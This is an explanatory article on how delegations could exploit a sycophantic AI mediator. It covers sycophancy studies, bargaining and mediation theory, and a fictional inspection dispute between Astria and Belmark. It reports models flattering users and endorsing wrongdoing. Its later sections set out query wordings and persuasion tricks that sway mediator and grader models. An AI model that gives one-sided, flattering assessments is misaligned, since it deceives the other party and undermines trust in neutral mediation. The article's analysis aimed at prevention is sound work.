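# How negotiating parties can exploit a sycophantic AI mediator, and how to prevent it

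## What an AI mediator does and why its agreeableness can be exploited

In mediation, a neutral third person helps the parties to a dispute reach their own agreement. The mediator may suggest terms, carry messages and calm tempers, but cannot impose an outcome. An arbitrator, by contrast, hears both sides and then issues a binding award. A speaker in the *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* from AAA-ICDR, a large American arbitration provider, warned against signing off on an award drafted by an AI tool, since the arbitrator might in effect have delegated the decision. A mediator has no such decision to delegate and can only influence the parties, which depends on their believing that the mediator favours neither of them.

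A mediator model is a language model that helps two or more parties reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. A party's delegation is the people who consult the model on that party's behalf, or the software acting for those people.

Mediators do much of their work in private sessions, which human mediators call caucuses, where one party talks to the mediator without the other seeing the conversation. Parties use these sessions to say things they could not safely say to each other, above all their reservation value, the worst terms they would accept. For example, two fictional states, Astria and Belmark, are negotiating how many short-notice inspections Astria may make of Belmark's missile plants each year. Astria opens by demanding 20 and Belmark by offering 4, but Astria would accept as few as 8 and Belmark as many as 12. Any number from 8 to 12 would suit both, but neither side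 knows that. A mediator who has heard both in private can propose 10 without revealing either side's limit to the other. If Astria learned that Belmark would accept 12, it would have little reason to settle for 10.

A joint brief is a statement of the dispute, given to the mediator, that both parties have contributed to and seen. A private assessment is an opinion on the merits that the mediator gives to one party in a private session.

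Some evidence suggests that language models can mediate disputes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with an AI playing the angry buyer. They had either no mediator, a novice human mediator or a mediator built on GPT-5. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and the apologies. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the novices did and suggested more trade-offs, but its advantage in finding deals that were better for both sides was only marginally significant. It worked in the disputants' shared chat, so the experiment did not test how it would behave when alone with one of them.

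### Adri, a mediator model for everyday disputes

Private sessions are central to Adri, Dyspute.ai's AI mediator. The company's founder, the lawyer Renee Jackson, described the design in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*. Adri is meant for disputes too small to justify paying for a human mediator, such as a withheld deposit or an unpaid refund.

Each party begins with a private intake chat, in which Adri asks what happened, which dates and documents matter, and what a resolution would look like. Adri then immediately makes a non-binding settlement proposal, whereas a human mediator might wait through hours of positioning. The parties vote to accept or reject it, and each can see the other's vote. Each can also give Adri private feedback. Adri revises its proposal and the parties vote again. At any point, they can make counteroffers or modify the terms themselves.

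Jackson's first version, launched in March 2025, had no human involved. Testers asked for one, and the rebuilt version is sold to professional mediators and mediation organisations, who invite the parties, can read everything, including the intake chats and private feedback, and decide case by case whether to intervene. A human or institution in this position is an overseer if both parties accept it.

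Adri's other protections include instructions to work only from the case file and to disregard any demographic information the model picks up. Blinding is stricter because it removes from the model's input anything that shows which party is asking, instead of relying on the model to disregard it.

Jackson left legal analysis out of Adri, so it does not estimate how a case would fare in court. Mediation providers have asked for something close to that, a score of how strong a party's claim is. Jackson is wary because a party might treat the score as a guarantee of winning, and because language models tend to be optimistic about anyone's case. Such a score would be a private assessment that a party could easily quote. Leaving it out prevents that, but a party can still use the private feedback to push the next proposal its way. Whether parties do so is unknown, because the pilot programmes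 had only begun to produce case data when Jackson gave the interview.

### How far AI has reached diplomacy

In disputes between states, AI has so far mostly helped human mediators prepare. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *AI and the Future of Mediation*, drew on a workshop that their think tank, CSIS, held with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. They think AI could help gather scattered information, translate, explore scenarios and monitor signed agreements. They want mediators to keep control of the process, and they recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios. The main worries about adoption at the workshop were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation, which also arise in the manipulations below. An Oxford report, *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), likewise treats AI as an aid to human-led conflict resolution, but expects it to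 support the parties' decisions as well as the mediators'.

Negotiating parties already use AI. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy in the talks over Ukraine, said that one can ask an AI to sketch a diplomatic agreement and then ask how the text could better reflect the Russian position, according to the Russian news agency АПН's report *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026). This is a legitimate use, in which one side consults its own assistant. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* distinguishes an AI that bargains for, coaches or supports one party from an AI that sits between the parties. It becomes a problem when a delegation asks a mediating AI how the text could better reflect the delegation's position and then presents the answer as neutral.

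No public report appears to document a delegation exploiting a mediator model's agreeableness. This offers little reassurance, because few delegations have had a shared mediator model to manipulate, and one that succeeded would probably not disclose it. The case for concern therefore has to rest on how the models behave and what parties stand to gain.

### How strongly models side with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour its user's views or interests beyond what the evidence supports. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured it in 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They calculated how often a model endorsed something the user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that took an explicit stand for or against it. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models' rate was on average 48 percentage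 points above the human rate of 39%. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On statements describing harmful actions, including deceit and forgery, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is most likely a difference in percentage points. In the preprint's data (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*), humans endorsed the user in 39.1% of explicit answers to the advice questions and the models in about 87%, a gap of 48 percentage points, or about 2.2 times as often. The 49 is close to the mean of 48, 51 and 47. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeated the 49% figure in *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do*, and Scientific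 American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gave 48 percent for the advice questions. Most readers would take either number to mean about one and a half times the human rate, which understates the gap.

However, the measure leaves out answers that took no explicit stand, which were most of the models' answers to the advice questions. When all answers are counted, two of the 11 models fall to about the human level. The models are also old by now, since the team tested them between March and August 2025.

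Cheng and colleagues then tested how sycophancy affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified. Participants whose conduct it treated as justified rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes.

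Some of the smaller findings matter more for mediation than the main one. The approving answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which a mediator is supposed to convey. Participants who saw their adviser as more objective were also swayed more by its approval, yet they were poor judges of objectivity. In the preprint, 7% of those who had dealt with a sycophantic model spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had dealt with a non-sycophantic one, a difference that was not significant. Because the title "mediator" implies neutrality, users of a mediator model may be easier to sway than users of an ordinary chatbot, though no one has tested this directly.

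### Why training on approval produces agreement

The main suspected cause of this agreeableness is the way developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Finally, developers train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

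Training can considerably amplify raters' slight preference for agreement. Suppose they pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The two answers' scores then differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting from its starting point. If the penalty has weight β, training to the optimum of the objective multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). When β is 0.1, the factor is about 7, so an assistant that initially gave each answer half the time would end up giving the agreeable one about 88% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but sycophancy can arise this way without anybody wanting it.

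People seem to prefer sycophantic answers. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated these answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model. The researchers think training on such ratings has probably already shifted models towards appeasement.

It is less clear how much agreement people want, because the comparison model in those experiments was instructed to disapprove. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one prompted to be more sycophantic, and participants found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. People may prefer agreement to condemnation without wanting unlimited agreement. That would fit the paper's finding that all of the 54 other models it checked, from eight companies, leaned towards the user, and that this tendency has shown no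 significant upward trend since 2024.

### Why good results for honest users do not settle the matter

The main experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann is the best argument against worrying about sycophancy. It ran in March 2026 with 1,510 participants and 30 kinds of decision, among them dividing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to invest in shares. Each participant faced ten of these, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The group that decided alone is an advantage over the work of Cheng and colleagues, who had no such group.

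The ordinary chatbot was plainly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who had decided alone. Their errors also shrank on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. With the more sycophantic version, where the supporting share rose to 77%, the moderating effect almost disappeared. Sycophancy did push people towards their leanings, then, but at ordinary levels the useful information in the answers outweighed it. According to the paper, results may differ on matters closer to people's identity, and a dispute over national security could well be one of those.

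The result depends on the user hearing the whole answer and wanting to decide well. Suppose Astria's delegation asks the mediator model about its demand for 12 inspections and gets five considerations in favour and three against, roughly the ratio in the experiment. An adviser who wants to know whether 12 is reasonable reads all eight, and the three against may do some good. But if a press officer who wants to win the argument publishes only the five in favour, the people in Belmark and the television viewers they are meant to persuade never see the considerations against, which are what moderated the participants in the experiment.

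The same data also show that a delegation could easily steer the answer. For each task, the researchers sent the chatbot two standard opening messages, one for each leaning. Stating a leaning made the model 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration on that side in its first reply. Unlike the participants, who stated their real leanings, a delegation can state whichever one it finds useful.

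### Three manipulations at the inspection talks

Astria's simplest move is to word its query to get an answer in its favour. A joint brief would ask the mediator whether 12 inspections a year is a reasonable limit, given what each side has submitted. In a private session, Astria instead asks whether 12 is the least a responsible government could accept after Belmark's past concealment. The framing gain is how much more often the mediator favours a party when that party words the query than when the query is a joint brief. If the mediator backs the limit of 12 in 50% of its answers to the joint brief and 70% of its answers to Astria's version, Astria's framing gain is 20 percentage points.

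Astria can then publish the private assessment, announcing that the neutral mediator both states chose found its demand reasonable. It can also use selective disclosure, which means asking many times or in many ways and publishing only the answer that helps. This would work to some extent even with a mediator that isn't sycophantic, because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but sycophancy reduces the number of attempts needed.

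Astria may also want to know how far Belmark will go. Belmark has told the mediator in a private session that its limit is 12. Astria can ask the mediator whether an offer of 11 would be a waste of time, whether 13 would end the talks, and why it answered one question but not the other. Leakage is any information about one party's confidential position that the other can learn from the mediator's answers, including hints and refusals. If the mediator encourages an offer of 11 but is evasive about 13, Astria has learned nearly everything it wanted to know, even though the mediator never stated the number.

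## What a party gains by misleading any mediator

Parties had reasons to mislead mediators long before AI. A mediator's proposals depend on what each side says it needs, so a side that claims to need more may get more. In the early 1980s, economists worked out how strong this temptation is and how much harm it does.

### Why exaggeration pays

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a buyer and a seller who each make a sealed offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint; otherwise they don't trade. A mediator applies the same rule if it believes the limit each side states in private and proposes the midpoint whenever those limits allow a deal.

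Suppose a mediator sets the price halfway between the cost a seller reports and the value a buyer reports, with no deal if the reported cost is higher. Each side knows only its own true figure, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A seller with a cost of 40 who faces an honest buyer earns 9 points on average by reporting 40 and 12 by reporting 60, because the better price more than makes up for the lost deals. Buyers have the same incentive to understate their value.

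When both sides exaggerate, they can reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own alone. In the linear equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus 25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus about 8.3. The seller with a cost of 40 therefore asks for 51.7. Asking for one point more would raise the price by half a point in the 35% of cases where the buyer bids higher, an average gain of about 0.175. It would also lose the deal in the 1.5% of cases where the bid falls within that extra point. Each of those deals was worth 11.7 points to the seller, so the average loss is also about 0.175, and the seller has no reason to ask for more.

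A buyer with a value of 60 bids 48.3, which is less than the seller's ask of 51.7, so the two lose a deal worth 20. Trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. This occurs 28% of the time, although a deal would benefit both sides 50% of the time. The deals that fail are the less valuable ones, so the parties still realise 84% of the possible gains.

Astria and Belmark would also fail to reach a deal. Suppose each side's limit could be anywhere from 0 to 20 inspections a year. Astria, which would accept as few as 8, would ask for an average of 10.3 a year, while Belmark, which would accept as many as 12, would offer 9.7.

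### No bargaining procedure removes the temptation

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, under certain assumptions, no procedure, however clever, can ensure that the parties trade if and only if the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem assumes that each party's value is private, is independent of the other's, and could fall anywhere in a continuous range that overlaps with the other party's range. It also assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, that a given sum of money is worth the same to them whether or not they trade, that neither takes part if it expects to lose by doing so, and that no outsider puts in money.

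The proof covers every procedure by replacing each one with an equivalent in which the parties privately report their values to an intermediary, who then makes the moves they would have made. If a party could gain by lying to the intermediary, it would not have been playing its best strategy in the original procedure. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to examine procedures in which honesty is the best policy. Such a procedure must leave a low-cost seller at least as well off as if it had claimed a higher cost, and a high-value buyer at least as well off as if it had claimed a lower value. In the example, if every worthwhile deal went through, the rewards needed to keep the two parties honest would average 33.3 points in total, but the deals would yield only 16.7, so an outsider would have to cover the difference.

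They also showed that, in this example, no procedure yields more in total than the 84% that the midpoint rule yields when both sides exaggerate as described above.

The theorem depends on its assumptions, however. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal and gives nobody a reason to lie. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also possible when the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. States negotiating over missiles may well be that risk-averse, so the theorem does not mean the inspection talks must fail.

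### How much a party's words can convey

Delegations argue as well as submit numbers, and much of what they say is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. When their interests differ, the sender can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The sender can convey more when their interests are closer.

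Suppose Astria's intelligence service knows how serious Belmark's past concealment was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Astria wants the mediator to act as though it were 12 points worse. If the mediator believed whatever figure Astria reported, Astria would add 12 to the true one. A mediator that expected this would subtract 12, and Astria would then add more. In the standard version of the game, where every figure is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the error, Astria can credibly convey only whether the figure is below or above 26. The mediator acts on 13 if told "below" and on 63 if told "above". If the true figure is exactly 26, Astria wants the mediator to act on 38, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If Astria wanted to add 25 points or more, it could not credibly convey anything about the figure.

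*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested eight language models as senders. Unless a prompt described the ranges, the models mostly stated the true figure plus the exaggeration they were supposed to want. A receiver who took that figure at face value would have given the sender exactly what it wanted, but one who had learned the pattern could subtract the exaggeration, leaving the sender with no gain.

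### When a go-between adds nothing

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, pointed out that a party with a reason to bluff to its opponent has the same reason to bluff to a mediator, if the mediator will believe the party and the opponent will believe the mediator. So a party may mislead the mediator even when they speak in confidence.

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) gives an example in which two countries dispute something worth 100 points. Suppose the first country has a 40% chance of winning a war. War would cost it 10 points and the second country either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. The first country can demand 50, which the second will accept in either case, or 90, which the second will accept only if war would cost it 50. The larger demand yields 60 on average, so the first country makes it and accepts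 a 50% chance of war.

The second country could avert that war by admitting when its costs are high, but it would then receive only 10 points, compared with 50 if it claimed low costs. It therefore claims low costs whatever its actual costs are, and the first country learns nothing from the claim. Sending the claim through a mediator doesn't change these payoffs.

Fey and Ramsay proved that this holds generally when the parties are uncertain about each other's costs of fighting. If either side can refuse a settlement, and the mediator has no information of its own and no power to reward or punish, mediation can produce only the outcomes that direct talks could. This is true whether the mediator is neutral or biased.

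Their evidence fits this moderately well. In their reanalysis of data on 688 disputes, mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite estimates by the political scientist Savun that mediation succeeds 1.4% of the time when the mediator has no independent information, and 39.7% of the time when it has a great deal. But Savun's measure is based on embassies, trade and alliances, which may give a mediator leverage as well as information. In a laboratory simulation of a border dispute that they also cite, mediators who only relayed messages did not improve the parties' payoffs, but they did make agreement more likely, which fits the theorem poorly.

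### Why parties may not believe a neutral mediator

Even when a mediator knows something useful, the parties have to believe it. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, was mediating between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. He sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri replied that the British wouldn't fight. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it had been false.

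Kydd argues that a neutral mediator has a similar problem. A mediator who cares only about preventing war has reason to tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not this is true, because the warning encourages both to concede. Neither side therefore has reason to believe it. A mediator who leans somewhat towards the side being warned is more credible, because they would rather not recommend that it concede unnecessarily. Kydd's example is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who warned Serbia's leader Slobodan Milošević in 1999 to take a NATO ground invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms, although Kydd notes a competing account in which Russia no longer sided with him and the threatened invasion was unimportant.

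A sycophantic mediator is not necessarily credible to everyone, even though it leans towards whoever is talking to it, because Kydd's argument also sets an upper limit on the bias. A mediator that favours the listener too strongly will hide the need for a concession that the listener would choose to make if it knew the facts. A mediator model fails Astria in this way if it reassures Astria that it can hold out for 13 inspections when Belmark would walk away at 13.

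### What a mediator can add by keeping secrets

In a more hopeful line of theory, the mediator helps by passing on less than it knows. The economist Roger Myerson illustrated the idea with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, and the sender releases a pigeon in only one of them. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and still gives a one-in-three chance to the situation in which the sender releases one. If the pigeon were reliable, its absence would tell the receiver which situation held. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, describe a mediator as blurring messages in the same way, so that the receiver does not draw conclusions the sender fears. The sender could blur its own messages but would usually be tempted to cheat, whereas the mediator is bound by a rule.

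Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, applied this to conflicts in which each side is privately either strong or weak. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points, war would destroy 20 of them, and each side has a 40% chance of being strong. Equally matched sides that fight get 40 each, while a strong side that fights a weak one gets 60 and leaves it 20. Each side reports its strength to the mediator in private. With these figures, the best rule in their analysis works as follows:

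- If both report weakness, the mediator proposes an equal split.
- If only one reports strength, the mediator proposes 60 for the strong side and 40 for the weak one three-quarters of the time, and an equal split otherwise.
- If both report strength, the mediator proposes an equal split 37.5% of the time. Otherwise it quits, and war follows.

A strong side offered 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak, and the rule makes the two equally likely. Fighting would bring it either 40 or 60, an average of 50, so it has no reason to refuse. If it knew its opponent was weak, it would fight. A weak side has no reason to claim to be strong, because the risk that the mediator will quit means it expects 47 points whether it lies or tells the truth. War breaks out in 10% of cases, compared with 13.3% under the best arrangement in which the two sides tell each other the truth directly.

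This is consistent with Fey and Ramsay, who analyze disputes in which a party's secret is its own cost of fighting. In Hörner and colleagues' analysis, the secret is the party's strength, which also determines how well its opponent would do in a war. A mediator can therefore help by keeping a strong side unsure how strong its opponent is.

The rule also requires the mediator to walk away after certain reports from the parties, even though another proposal might bring peace. Kydd doubts that a human mediator who wants to prevent war would do this. Hörner and colleagues say that some mediators and disputants recognise the value of such a commitment, but concede that without it mediation may be no better than direct talks. Software could in principle follow the rule more reliably than a diplomat, provided the parties cannot persuade it to break the rule.

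### How sycophancy makes misleading the mediator more profitable

A sycophantic mediator weakens each of these defences, starting with independent information. If Astria claims that it needs at least 12 inspections, a sceptical mediator can ask how likely 8 would be to uncover a hidden missile, check the calculation and compare the figure with earlier treaties. Astria's claim is then no longer cheap talk, because it can fail these checks. A sycophantic model may be able to run the same checks but accept the claim because Astria made it, much as the chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with Reddit writers who were in the wrong. Personal quarrels differ greatly from arms control, but a delegation would want the same kind of deference.

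In a related result, *Mediated Persuasion* (2020) finds that when a sender tries to persuade a receiver through a mediator, the receiver can benefit from the mediator only if the mediator wants to reveal more than the sender does. A mediator that adopts the sender's aims therefore leaves the receiver no better off than it would be without a mediator.

Sycophancy also removes the penalty for bluffing. In the example from Hörner and colleagues' analysis, suppose the mediator always proposed an equal split when both sides claimed to be strong, because it didn't want to disappoint them by quitting. A weak side would then expect 54.5 points from lying and 47 from telling the truth. And if a strong side could question the mediator until it learned that its opponent was weak, it would refuse the equal split, so weak sides would have less reason to admit their weakness.

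### Why both sides exploit the mediator and both lose

The table below uses the midpoint rule to show what two delegations gain on average, in points, when each can either be candid or exaggerate. The seller's gain is listed first. A candid party reports its true limit to a mediator that believes it. A party that exaggerates uses the equilibrium formula given earlier, except where this would mean trading at a loss.

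| | Buyer is candid | Buyer exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller is candid** | 8.3, 8.3 | 5.2, 10.7 |
| **Seller exaggerates** | 10.7, 5.2 | 7.0, 7.0 |

The seller and the buyer each gain by exaggerating, whatever the other does. So both exaggerate, and each gets 7.0 instead of the 8.3 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

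A mediator that tests claims can make candour the better choice. Against a candid opponent, a party gains about 2.3 points by exaggerating. If the mediator caught exaggeration one time in four, and a party that was caught lost 10 points through lost credibility, the expected loss would be 2.5 points, which is more than the gain. If a sycophantic mediator caught it one time in twenty, the expected loss would be half a point and exaggeration would still be the better choice.

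Parties that expect to negotiate again might stay candid for fear of retaliation, as players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma sometimes cooperate for the same reason. But a party can retaliate only if it notices that the other has cheated, and private sessions make that difficult.

### Whether two exaggerations cancel out

Courts work tolerably well although each lawyer argues for one side, and a judge who knows this can allow for it. Under the midpoint rule, however, exaggeration by both sides can prevent a sale even when it leaves the midpoint unchanged. The seller with a cost of 40 asks for 51.7, and the buyer with a value of 60 offers 48.3. The midpoint is 50, as it would have been had both been honest, but the sale fails because the seller asks for more than the buyer offers.

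The price stays fair only while both sides exaggerate equally. One delegation may be better at wording its queries, have its own copy of the mediator model to rehearse on, or have enough staff to ask the same question hundreds of times and pick the best answer. In the extreme case in the table, where only one side exaggerates, that side gets 10.7 points and its opponent gets 5.2.

Inequality between the parties also makes it harder to agree on a remedy. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an invented example in which two parties choose AI agents to bargain for them, and only the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. When each chooses what is best for itself, both get a payoff of 3.90, although stronger agents without the tool would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. Banning the tool raises their combined payoff from 7.80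 to 8.47 but lowers the second party's payoff slightly, to 3.85, so that party might well veto the ban. A delegation that is better at exploiting a mediator has a similar reason to oppose safeguards.

The damage to trust also does not cancel out when both parties exploit the mediator. Once Astria and Belmark each know that the other has been coaxing favourable answers out of it, both have reason to ignore everything it tells them, including accurate warnings. Galtieri ignored an accurate warning, and Argentina went on to fight the war.

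### Parties that want something other than agreement

All of this assumes that the parties want a deal on good terms. *Devious Objectives and the Disputants' View of International Mediation* (Richmond, 1998) questions that assumption about human diplomacy. A party may enter mediation to gain time to regroup, find an ally, draw in other countries or save face. It may also want the process to legitimise its position and status, or may prolong the talks to avoid making concessions that would hurt it. The article is theoretical, so it does not establish how common these motives are.

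These motives call for different precautions. If Belmark is using the talks to gain time to move its missiles, the threat that the mediator will quit deters it only if the talks might end before the missiles are moved. A mediator model that readily agrees to explore one more option would help Belmark stall. If Astria mainly wants legitimacy, a single favourable private assessment can provide it, even if the talks then collapse. Saving face is often harmless, and a mediator that helps Belmark's government present a concession as its own idea may make a treaty possible. An overseer who saw only one session would have trouble telling these motives apart, since a party that is stalling and a party looking for a dignified way to concede might both ask for another round of drafting.

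## How a delegation can word its queries to get a favourable assessment

In a private session, a mediator model has little information beyond what the delegation types, and the delegation chooses the facts, their order and the tone of the request. Researchers have varied these while keeping the underlying question the same, though mostly with everyday decisions, exam questions and court cases rather than treaty talks. The table adapts the wordings they tested to Astria's demand for 12 inspections a year.

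| Lever | Plain wording | Wording that favours Astria |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting instead of asking | Are 12 inspections a year reasonable? | Twelve inspections a year are reasonable. |
| Expressing certainty | We think 12 may be reasonable. | We are certain that 12 is reasonable. |
| Adding a tag question | Is 12 reasonable? | Twelve is reasonable, maybe? |
| Claiming the position as one's own | One party believes that 12 is reasonable. | We believe that 12 is reasonable. |
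| Invoking authority or flattery | Please check our calculation. | Leading experts endorsed our calculation, as someone of your judgement will see. |
| Asking a narrow question | Which is fairer, 8 or 12? | Would 12 be enough to deter cheating? |
| Giving only one side's facts | Belmark hid missiles in the past but has since opened two plants to visitors. | Belmark hid missiles in the past. |

### Asserting instead of asking

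*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, examines how the wording of a query affects sycophancy. The researchers started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten assertions, split evenly between the two opposing views. Some were flat statements, some began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. Two models then graded each answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum score of 15.

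Answers to questions scored near zero for sycophancy, and answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. The gap is in how sycophantic the answers were graded, not in how often the models agreed, and most scores were low, with a median of 1. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because a question states no opinion and so gives the model less to agree with. A delegation that wants approving sentences to quote will still do better if it words its query as an assertion.

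The likely mechanism is the training on raters' approval described earlier, since an assertion tells the model what agreement would be.

Assertions can also overturn an answer the model has already given. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged them with a different answer. The models switched 84.5% of the time when the user only asserted the other answer, but 56.1% of the time when the user supplied another model's full reasoning for it. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because the version with reasoning also told the model to consider its own earlier analysis. Still, the bare assertion made models abandon 76% of the answers they had got right. These models, which include GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, are now more than a year old.

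### Sounding certain

Dubois and colleagues also found that sycophancy rose with the user's certainty, but by less at each step. On the scale of their statistical model, moving from a question to a flat statement added 2.8, from a statement to a belief 0.9, and from a belief to a conviction only 0.1. Once Astria has said that it believes 12 is reasonable, it gains little by adding that it is convinced.

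In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added a sentence to each prompt that pushed the model, with varying certainty, towards an answer or towards its opposite. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times as often the model gave the answer when pushed towards it as when pushed towards the opposite, so 0 means the push made no difference and 1 means ten times as often. On moral disputes from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 1.3 times as often) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (about 3.3 times). When the task was to pick the better of two written responses, Mistral's average was 1.35 (about 22 times).

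The effect generally grew as the user sounded more certain, and it was strongest when the user pushed their view as a command. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on debate questions, where it moved away from the user's view when the user sounded most certain. With some models, a delegation that sounds sure can therefore do worse than one that just asks.

### Tag questions

A tag question turns a statement into a request for confirmation, as in "Twelve is reasonable, right?" In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) put such questions to 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's own preference for one would cancel out. The table gives the average share of yes answers.

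| Wording | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more with the hesitant tag than with the confident one. Some of this may be because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which a model can accept for both names. But the gap remained when the user asked whether to go with Luna, where that reading is less natural.

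The confident tag has become less effective over time. With the wording in the first row, adding "right?" made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 percentage points more often than the neutral question did, but made GPT-6.1 Sol agree 28 points less often. Claude Fable 5.1 answered yes to 48% of the neutral questions, 18% of those ending in "right?" and 64% of those ending in "maybe?"

Writing "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Even newer models that seem to resist users who fish for approval gave way to this wording. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when asked to confirm with "right?", but 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option, saying yes about 96% of the time. Parikh concludes that the models react to the form of the request and not to the pressure behind it.

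Astria should therefore avoid "right?" and write "Our cabinet has settled on 12. Is that reasonable?" If the neutral question stands in for a joint brief, this wording would have an average framing gain of 24 points. The real figure could be quite different, because naming a cat is very different from negotiating a treaty, and a model limited to yes or no might answer no when it would otherwise decline to choose.

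### Claiming the position as one's own

Astria gains little by writing "we believe" instead of "one party believes", because most of its advantage comes from asserting its view rather than asking a question. On the scale used above, Dubois and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2 between "I believe" and "the user believes", compared with 2.8 between a question and a flat statement.

A delegation can sway the mediator merely by mentioning an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of the answer a user proposes from the effect of the user's stance towards the model's own answer, such as "I think you are wrong". For short factual questions, the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the persuasive effect. If Astria mentions 12 in passing when it asks how many inspections an earlier treaty allowed, the mediator's answer may shift towards 12, even if Astria never claims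 that 12 is right. A filter that deleted every "we believe" would still leave the number in the query.

### Authority, flattery and sympathy

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether a persuasive sentence could win marks for bad work. They asked 14 models to mark mathematical solutions containing deliberate errors on a scale from 0 to 5. They then added a sentence irrelevant to the mathematics, such as a claim that an expert had checked the solution, praise for the marker's expertise, a plea of difficult circumstances, or a statement that the marker had supported the same reasoning before.

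For four of the models, the paper counts how often each technique raised the average mark across six sets of problems, or 24 combinations per technique. An appeal to the effort that went into the solution worked in 23 of them, the appeal to the marker's past judgements in 22, the claimed expert in 18, flattery in 16 and the plea for pity in only 7.

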